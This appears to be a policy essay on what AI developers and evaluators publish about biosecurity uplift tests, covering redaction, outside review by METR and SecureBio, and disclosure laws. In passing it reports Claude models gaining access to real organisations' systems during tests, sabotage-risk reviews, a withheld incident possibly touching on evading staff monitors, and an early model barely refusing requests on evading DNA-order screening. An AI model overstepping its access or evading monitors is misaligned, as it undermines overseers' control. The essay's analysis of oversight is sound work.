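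One possible source of the warnings was William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him doing this was reportedly among the material found in Afghanistan.

Lewis and colleagues state as fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme, but there are other explanations. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, before al-Zawahiri wrote his message.

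These accounts could all be partly true. Al-Qaeda might have wanted a weapon of mass destruction for years and turned to biology because its enemies seemed afraid of it. But the message is one man's explanation of his own interest, and he wrote it to persuade a colleague to pursue the idea. He might have mentioned the enemy's fear because it was a good argument.

The programme also failed. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain. The group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion in 2001. If warnings did cause the programme, they drew al-Qaeda towards a weapon it could not make, and the people involved might otherwise have worked on something more achievable. An attention hazard does the most damage when the warning is accurate and the reader has the means to act on it. A report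 that a particular AI model helps novices past a specific obstacle would come closer to meeting both conditions than Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar did.

Lewis and colleagues give an older example, in which Japan concluded from the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using biological weapons in war that Western powers considered them useful. Japan then developed them and used them in the Second World War. This programme was much larger and did enormous harm, but the treaty was one of many influences on a state that was arming itself anyway.

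The historical evidence consists largely of one message with several competing explanations and one inference about a government's motives. Both concern government warnings about a whole class of weapon, and neither shows what effect a technical report on an AI model would have. They make attention hazards credible but don't show how common such hazards are.

### Why harm from publication is hard to observe

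Attackers rarely explain where they got an idea, and a failed or abandoned plot may never become public. If investigators recover a suspect's reading material, it may include dozens of books and articles, and nobody can tell what the suspect would have done without a particular one. Al-Zawahiri's message is unusual because he named a cause in it.

Large attacks are also so rare that the absence of one is only weak evidence that a publication did no harm. Suppose that a publication either had no effect, leaving a 1% chance of a large attack each year, or doubled the chance to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years would be about 90% in the first case and 82% in the second. Someone who started out 50% confident that the publication had doubled the risk should still be about 47% confident after ten years without an attack. Yet if such an attack would kill a million people, the extra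 percentage point would mean an average of 10,000 more deaths a year.

The benefits of publication are easier to see than its harms, because the people who use a result have every reason to say so. CDC staff, for example, could describe their trip to Cambodia in a journal. Corrected errors also appear in print, but there is no record of an attack that didn't happen because an editor cut a paragraph. Adding up the documented benefits and harms would therefore favour publication even if the true balance were close.

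Some institutions have tried to make these decisions more systematic. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, with an independent body overseeing the process. Researchers would have to state their reasons, and decisions would be easier to compare. But the probability score would still be an expert's guess, because scoring doesn't supply the missing evidence.

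Evaluators could safely measure a small part of the effect. They could give people a harmless technical puzzle with many possible approaches and show a random half of them a report that identifies the kind of approach that worked for others but gives no instructions. The difference in success between the two groups would show how much a lead helps someone already trying to solve the problem. It would not show how many people a report might inspire to try, which is the part of an attention hazard relevant to al-Zawahiri's message.

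While so much remains unknown, evaluators have some reason to withhold a detail at first if they aren't sure it is safe, because they can publish it later but can't take it back. But outsiders can influence a company's decision to release a model only if they see the evidence in time, and by the time publishing seems safe, the company may have replaced the model.

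## Deciding which details to publish

Most disagreement about publishing uplift studies concerns a few details. Hardly anyone objects to reporting how many people took part, and nobody proposes publishing the advice that got a participant past a dangerous step. Evaluators can therefore decide on each detail separately instead of publishing or withholding the whole report.

The table shows why readers need each part of a report and what an attacker could gain from it. The last column gives the audience the Frontier Model Forum would normally allow for that part.

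| Part of the report | Why readers need it | What an attacker could gain | Forum's usual audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | To judge whether the test resembles the danger | A list of the routes that experts fear | Public in outline, trusted networks in full |
| Methods | To look for bias and repeat the study | A list of the skills an attack requires | Public in outline; for uplift trials, details only to trusted networks or private |
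| Sample tasks | To see how hard and relevant the test is | Little from a harmless task; a lead or an answer from a hazardous one | Public if harmless |
| Participants | To know whom the result applies to | Almost nothing | Public |
| Models tested | To connect the result to a product | Which model to use | Public, unless the result reveals a weakness |
| Elicitation | To judge whether a low score reflects inability | Ways to get more out of the model | Effort public, techniques to trusted networks |
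| Scores | To see the size of the effect | Whether the model is worth using | Public |
| Analysis | To check the calculations and the conclusion | Which steps the model makes easier | Calculations public, detailed interpretation to trusted networks |
| Limitations | To avoid reading too much into the result | Perhaps which dangers nobody has tested | Public |

Companies can usually publish scores safely in more detail than they do, because an attacker would learn only how much the model helps on average. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards report how well people and the model each did alone and how well they did together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the absolute difference from the success rates, but they can't recover the success rates from a ratio alone.

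An outline of the threat model is often enough for readers. A sample text by McCaslin and colleagues describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known dangerous agent. Readers can check whether the participants resemble that group without learning which agent the evaluators have in mind or how they expect the group to make it.

Redaction can make a sample task safe while leaving it informative. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and the method but keep the question's structure, the length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Readers can see that the model had to write a long procedure instead of picking from a list, but they still have to trust the graders on whether its answer was correct.

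### Three audiences and two defaults

The Forum sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Eleven are public, including the research question, the participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Four go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. These four are full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and the techniques evaluators used to strengthen the model.

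The private tier contains training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. Evaluators would share these only with people who need them to make the model safer, such as its developer or a national security agency. They could tell more people about a weakness once the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, sorts readers in much the same way in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of an international network of such institutes. Its minimum list for any evaluation has five items:

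- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what the evaluators measured and how
- the model and settings
- the uncertainty and limitations
- any conflicts of interest.

The Forum's proposal has no separate entry for conflicts of interest, which is a significant omission because the companies proposing it test their own products.

The two proposals also start from opposite defaults. The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so creates no hazard. The AAIMES Network post recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, ways of attacking a model, and test questions that could end up in training data. Since there is little evidence about whether publishing a given detail causes harm, the default will often determine whether it is published.

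Test questions are an exception because a model's scores mean little if developers have trained it on them, not because the questions would help attackers. The Forum likewise keeps training data private partly for commercial reasons. If a report gives "security" as the reason for every omission, readers can't tell whether a missing detail is dangerous, embarrassing or commercially valuable. Evaluators could state the kind of reason for each omission at almost no risk.

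### What three system cards left out

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, is more specific about what readers need. It has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer |
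| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answers, and how people or models graded the responses |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and how they sought its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
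| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review, and disagreements |

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum requirements. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. But the score measures only how well a company describes its tests, so a report could get the maximum score even if the tests were useless.

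To meet the interpretation criteria, a company would have to state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion. Publishing these facts may embarrass the company, but it would give an attacker almost no help in building a weapon.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison used 23. For 16 of these, at least one card met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of the 16, at least one card met it fully. No card met any of the other seven.

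Individual tests did much worse than that combined record. The best-described test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19. All three companies omitted sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed their conclusions.

Filling some of the other gaps was harmless and changed how the results looked. The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts answered a harder version of the test.

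OpenAI had also used an easier version of that test, in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have seen no progress. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

All three graders had helped write the standard. To limit the effect of their own judgement, two of them usually graded each test separately before all three discussed it, and the companies could object before the grades were final. The cards predate the standard, so the low scores don't show that the companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

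### Results with and without safeguards

To interpret a score, readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get by stealing the model or getting around its protections, while tests with safeguards show what those protections block.

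A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it might be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, but the developer shouldn't release its weights. A model that knows little but answers every dangerous request may be safe for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable successor. Which of the two looks safer depends on whether a company reports only refusals or only knowledge.

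Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. To estimate the models' underlying knowledge, they used chemistry questions mild enough that the models rarely refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. But when the researchers turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1 complied with no more than 15%. The two models would have looked almost equally risky on the knowledge test alone.

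The same pair of figures would also help an attacker choose between models, because it identifies one that has the relevant knowledge and provides it when asked. Publishing the pair therefore conflicts with the Forum's advice not to draw undue attention to such models. The Forum does accept publishing overall risk levels with and without safeguards, so the disagreement is about how precise the public figures should be.

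Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least say publicly whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the exact results to a government institute that would write a public summary. Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold reveals less to attackers, but it also hides changes to the threshold. When Anthropic changed its threshold for critical failures, readers needed the average it published to see that Claude Mythos Preview would have met the old one.

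### Elicitation and the methods of uplift trials

The proposals conflict most clearly over elicitation. The Forum would let evaluators publish the number of hours they spent, or broad principles such as giving the model tools, but would keep the techniques within trusted networks. Many of the experts it consulted disagreed. A report must describe how evaluators designed the prompts, which tools and computing limits they used, and any retraining to fully meet McCaslin and colleagues' standard. Evaluators may leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and issues an attestation.

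Evaluators would avoid much of this conflict by publishing some techniques and withholding others. Letting a model search the web, think for longer or try a question five times can raise its score, but these methods are widely known, so mentioning them in a report gives attackers little help. A way around a particular model's safeguards could help an attacker immediately, so evaluators should keep it private. Retraining falls between the two because the idea is widely known, but a well-chosen set of training examples may not be.

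Readers most need to know about the ordinary techniques when a company says its model can't do something. Anthropic had published the time and token limits for its RNA design test, so outside reviewers could argue that those limits had held Mythos 5.1 back. They couldn't have made that argument if Anthropic had written only "We made extensive efforts."

The Forum also says detailed methods for uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Recent practice has been more open. Hong and Kleinman published the tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, the standard for success at each, the rules for both groups and the models available. The Forum helped pay for that trial, as it announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The Forum's tiers date from March 2025, and its *Publications* page, with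 entries up to July 2026, lists no newer version.

Publishing those methods seems right because the tasks were harmless, universities teach the techniques, and outsiders needed the details to see why the trial had so little statistical power. A trial of rarer skills might justify more secrecy, because an attacker could learn from its list of tasks which of many techniques matter.

Amazon's planning trial is a harder case. Gupta and colleagues published the entry requirements, the stages of each attack, the measures and the rule for material uplift. These details help other evaluators without showing how to carry out an attack. They also named the radiological domain as the only one with material uplift. Amazon had already retrained the model and updated its filters, which fits the Forum's advice to hold back a finding about an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. But these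 changes covered only Amazon's model, and other companies' models may give similar help.

Amazon could have told those companies privately, but leaving the result out of the paper would hardly have hidden it from the public. If the paper had reported no material uplift for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and omitted the fourth domain, any attentive reader would have guessed why.

### When disclosure depends on the result

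The Forum marks eight of its 18 categories as dependent on the result, including the models tested, the sample tasks and the main findings. Its footnotes add the exact field of biology and the description of participants. The result matters because a method of questioning a model is harmless to describe if it produced nothing useful, but may be dangerous to describe if it got novices past a difficult step.

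However, readers can learn the rule evaluators use to decide which details to publish. For example, if 80 of 100 trials show little uplift and 20 show a lot, evaluators might publish 76 of the 80 reassuring trials in detail, but only two of the 20 alarming ones, and publish the rest in outline.

| | Little uplift | Large uplift | Share with large uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports | 76 | 2 | 3% |
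| Outline reports | 4 | 18 | 82% |
| All trials | 80 | 20 | 20% |

An attacker who sees an outline can be fairly confident that the model is worth trying, and researchers who rely on the detailed reports will underestimate the danger. For example, if the models add two percentage points in the reassuring trials and 20 in the alarming ones, the average gain is 5.6 points across all trials but about 2.5 in the detailed reports.

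Gaps in a report are a weaker signal today because companies leave out so much for other reasons. For example, all three system cards from spring 2025 lacked sample questions, so readers could infer nothing about a particular model from their absence. As reporting becomes more consistent, an unusual gap will stand out more.

Letting the results determine how much is published also makes it easier for a company to hide bad news. An alarming result may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so the company has a commercial reason to say little about it and can cite security as the reason.

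Evaluators could avoid much of this by deciding what to publish before they know the result. They already register their analysis plans in advance, as Hong and Kleinman did, and could register a list of what they will publish at the same time. The list would include every detail that would be safe to publish even after the worst plausible result. Evaluators would publish those details whatever the result, and withhold all others even if the result was reassuring.

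The Frontier Model Forum held back a benchmark and the papers about it pending a review of information hazards. Reviewers who see a finished study know its result, and their decision about what to publish can reveal it. To avoid this, they would need to agree on the report's format before the study is finished, and then check only that the report follows it.

Evaluators who use a fixed format still publish alarming headline figures, and to hide those they would have to withhold reassuring figures too. Withholding both doesn't seem worthwhile for known kinds of weapon, since developers often reveal the overall judgement anyway when they announce stronger safeguards. Evaluators would need an exception for a trial that discovers an entirely new threat. They should define the exception narrowly in advance and require approval from someone outside the company, because attackers could still infer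 from each use of it that something had happened.

### Sorting an invented trial

In an invented trial, 400 people with some scientific education attempt a harmless four-step laboratory task. Half have only the internet, and half also have an unreleased model without safeguards. In the internet-only group, 11 of 200 people (5.5%) finish.

In one version of the story, 12 people with the model finish, a gain of half a percentage point (95% confidence interval about −4 to 5). In the other, 50 finish, a gain of 19.5 points (about 13 to 26). Most of that gain comes from one step, where a particular way of questioning the model helps people get past a common failure.

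The middle columns show how the Forum's tiers apply to both results, which took some judgement where the Forum's categories are broad. The last column shows one format that the evaluators could choose before the trial.

| Detail | No clear effect | Large effect | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and broad field | Public | Public | Public |
| Participants | Public | Public, perhaps in less detail | Public |
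| Model's name | Public | Private until the developer fixes the weakness | Public on release |
| Sample task | Public | Public or trusted networks | Public, from a step chosen beforehand |
| Hours and tools used in elicitation | Public | Public | Public |
| Successful ways of questioning the model | Trusted networks | Private | Private |
| Success rate in each group | Public | Public, or only an overall risk level | Public, with the interval |
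| Success at each step | Trusted networks | Trusted networks or private | Trusted networks |
| Full threat model and protocol | Trusted networks | Trusted networks or private | Trusted networks |
| Conversations with the model | Trusted networks | Private | A review team named beforehand |
| Limitations and statistical power | Public | Public | Public |

Under the result-dependent rules, the public might read "high risk" in the second version without knowing whether the model doubled the success rate or more than quadrupled it. An attacker could also infer from the missing numbers that the effect was large. With the fixed format, the two reports would have the same headings and omit the same kinds of details. Everyone would learn that 25% of people succeeded with the model and 5.5% without it, but not which step became easier or how participants questioned the model.

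Withholding step-by-step results from the public would be a problem mainly when the evaluators found no clear effect. Those results would probably be harmless, and some researchers who could have found a mistake in them would never see them. Naming a review team in advance makes this less of a problem because at least one outside group could do the kind of reanalysis that changed the explanation for many failures in the 2025 trial.

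The format also depends on the model being unreleased. If a study finds a large effect, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release before it publishes the model's name. It loses that option once people have downloaded the model.

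## Checking what has been withheld: redactions, outside reviewers and law

Even if evaluators set a report's format in advance, readers can't see what the evaluators withhold. A company can give readers some reason to trust it by marking each redaction and by letting outsiders, or many of its own employees, read the full text. It can also submit to tests whose questions it has never seen. Anthropic has tried most of these methods since 2025, mainly in its reports on catastrophic risk.

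### What a marked redaction tells the reader

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The same ways of checking what was withheld would work for an uplift study, although the report didn't cover people using models to build weapons. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

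The company marked the location of each cut. This is better than a general notice that some details are missing, because readers can see which arguments depend on hidden evidence and which they can check for themselves.

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy listed four grounds for redaction, without limiting it to them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to note every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justifications will often be "very high-level". Readers may learn very little from a marked redaction. For example, the table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, lists one appendix only as redacted, without naming its subject.

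A redaction mark also reveals only text that someone wrote and then removed. The February report had no redaction mark for the contractor platforms that lacked biological filters, because its writers hadn't thought of them as a risk. Mowshowitz has a related worry about the August 2026 report, which calls its list of safety failures a "representative sample". Readers can't count the failures that the company left off the list, as they can with redactions.

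### What METR saw

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests and internal evidence about a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR also sent a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, asked written follow-up questions and interviewed key employees. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

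METR assessed what kind of information Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions weighed those reasons fairly against the public's interest, and whether the redacted text was relevant to any disagreement. It found that the redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all.

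An attestation is a public statement like this, in which an outsider says that it has seen withheld material and what it concluded. The most useful part of METR's attestation was that, of the redacted material, only some details about how much the models differed in capability affected its assessment. METR asked Anthropic to summarise those details, and the final report said that the company had shared an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Claude Opus 4. Readers still couldn't see the estimate, but they knew where they were relying on METR's word.

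Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version raised nine minor and three significant ones, partly because of those revisions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, though it thought Anthropic might be overconfident about detecting misaligned reasoning.

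It is good when review improves a report, but readers of the final version see less of the original disagreement. METR later addressed this problem when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the original version and another of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

A clean attestation should reassure readers more when the reviewer was more likely to find a problem and disclose it. Suppose one report in ten hides something that would change its conclusion. If a reviewer would expose the problem 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean review lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 10% to about 3%. If the reviewer would expose it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

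### A section that did not support its conclusion

METR has shown it will publish an unfavourable verdict. In one section, the February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR reviewed the section and concluded that it did not adequately support that claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because it had too few respondents, offered coarse answer options and was poorly framed, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The section's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

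METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Most of these faults lay in the reasoning, so publishing more of the text would not have fixed them. The miscounted answer is an exception, because readers who have only a summary of a survey can't recount the responses. METR also had more evidence than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence it already had from the Opus 4.6 review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

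Anthropic's policy does not guarantee a similar review of its evidence on weapons. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so significant that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore redact most of its evidence on biological uplift without triggering the requirement, as long as its models had not crossed the research threshold.

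METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research. The outside reviewers who questioned the biological and chemical evidence on Mythos 5.1 had access only to published material. Outside checking of uplift has therefore been weaker than a reader might assume from METR's reviews.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, could close this gap without a change to the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers.

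### The incident redacted in full

The Trust had not used that power when Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August. Anthropic did have one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

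Its review acknowledged the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, and called the text candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published: one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that the review considered among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. The review argued that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

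Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it left the incident redacted.

A company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, since the company trains it, writes its instructions and decides whether to publish its review. But this model could search internal messages for things the report left out, which someone with only an unredacted copy can't do. Its criticisms are also more credible than its praise, because Anthropic gained nothing commercially by publishing them.

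Outsiders can't easily judge whether the redaction was right. Mowshowitz connects it to a part of the report about monitoring how staff use the models, so a full account might have revealed a way to avoid the monitors. That would be a good reason to withhold the mechanism, but a weaker one to withhold the kind of behaviour, its seriousness and how long it went unnoticed. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that sort of information about its contractor platforms, with dates, numbers and the cause, after it had closed the gap.

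Employees are another check on redactions like this. Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and the company says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

If each of 200 readers had an independent 1% chance of exposing a serious falsehood, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. With ten readers, the chance would be about 10%. But employees aren't independent. They get much of their information from the same colleagues, many have a financial stake in the company, and each may assume that someone else has checked. The calculation also assumes that they read the report closely, though the August report and its accompanying material ran to 186 pages.

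### Public safety or commercial secrecy

METR agreed that everything Anthropic had redacted from the 2025 pilot was either a misuse risk or commercially sensitive. But when METR weighed the redactions against the need for transparency, it described Anthropic's interest as competitive, because the details would plausibly have helped the company's rivals. That interest is legitimate, but a company that withholds details to protect a training method shouldn't get credit for protecting the public.

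The two grounds also justify secrecy for different lengths of time. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two as rivals catch up, and the company could then publish it. Correct advice on a difficult step in making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades. If companies stated the ground for each redaction, they could set a date for lifting the commercial ones.

Readers can sometimes judge the reason given for a redaction by the kind of detail that is missing. For example, a company that cited "public safety" to withhold the number of people in a trial would deserve suspicion. But if a page of analysis is missing, only someone who has read it can tell whether the reason is sound.

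Most people with the full text could tell whether a passage was about a training method or a pathogen, but it takes a specialist to judge how much the passage about the pathogen would help an attacker. METR specialises in testing AI models, and a biosecurity organisation would be a better judge of a passage on virology. Anthropic's policy allows the company to divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. Reviewers also see everything except what Anthropic could not share without breaking the law or losing legal rights, so the company cannot withhold a passage from them for its commercial value or sensitivity alone.

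### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, has the biological expertise for such a review. In late 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
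| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, from one with all its public safeguards to one with no biological safeguards. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on some other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

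SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the new model refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders. OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers in this version, leaving only the model's own refusals. Earlier OpenAI models tested without the classifiers had refused every request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused every request throughout.

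The weakness therefore mattered mainly for people who could get past the classifiers or whom OpenAI had exempted from them. OpenAI had fixed it by the time SecureBio described it publicly, so the disclosure informed readers without helping attackers much. It is also some evidence of SecureBio's independence, since OpenAI would have looked better without it.

It is less clear how general the repair was. The updated model refused every request on the benchmark that had exposed the problem, but it might also have done so if OpenAI had trained it narrowly on requests of that kind. To tell the difference, testers need requests that the developer hasn't seen.

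### Questions the developer never sees

SecureBio keeps a set of tasks from each of its evaluations entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. If a model scored 60% on the shared tasks and 40% on equally hard private ones, the most likely explanation would be that the shared tasks had ended up in its training data.

A small held-out set can reveal only a large gap. At 95% confidence, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 questions and about seven with 200. But the more questions an evaluator holds back, the fewer other researchers can inspect for mistakes.

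SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, so that they can't see which questions to work on. It withholds the answers and forbids training on any part of the tests. However, when only the developer hosts a model, even held-out questions have to pass through the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the evaluator has little chance of verifying that it complies.

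Private tests also require readers to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Readers can't check whether SecureBio's hidden questions are good, and they depend on it to disclose any interference by a developer. SecureBio's redaction rules help by limiting what developers can remove. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio decides which material is hazardous, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society or governments, which keeps a company from presenting a commercial worry as a danger to the public. It also says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

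### Money, access and time

Reviewers can be too close to the companies they assess. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no funding for others. It discloses which arrangement applies, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

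Reviewers who take no money from companies still depend on them for access, and those who publish a harsh review may not get to see the next model. METR doesn't seem to have lost access by criticising the February report, since Anthropic also signed an agreement for it to investigate the incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic, METR has an initial eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information.

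With that access, METR could look for incidents the company missed. Members of Congress have found this hard to do by letter. A follow-up from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and time period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

Eight weeks is long compared with the time evaluators get before a release. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after that. That was enough time to deal with a problem that OpenAI could fix in about a week, but it would not have been enough for an uplift trial or for a finding that required substantial retraining.

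Reviews of written reports can take longer, but they tend to come after the decision. In 2025, METR published its verdict about ten weeks after the draft that Anthropic sent out for review, when the public had already been using Opus 4 for five months. Anthropic now asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. They receive it after the chief executive has approved it, at around the time it goes to the board. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may require this later. Until it does, an outside reviewer can embarrass the company or improve its next report, but will rarely change the decision.

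### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure, but they differ on who can see the full text.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

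SB 53 covers risks that include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is equivalent to using a baseline without AI in an uplift study, so a developer can't exclude information merely because a rival's model already provides it.

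Developers may redact information to the extent needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No outside reviewer automatically sees the unredacted version, but an investigator could later compare it with the public one, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, so the threat of exposure probably deters them more than the fine.

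Anthropic says its risk reports are not designed to meet every legal requirement and that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so readers can't assume that SB 53's redaction rules apply to every passage removed from a risk report.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and the two are broadly similar in what developers must publish and what they may redact. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports, so the state could have staff with time to question redactions.

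The EU's AI Act goes further because a public authority can see information withheld from the public. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

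The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

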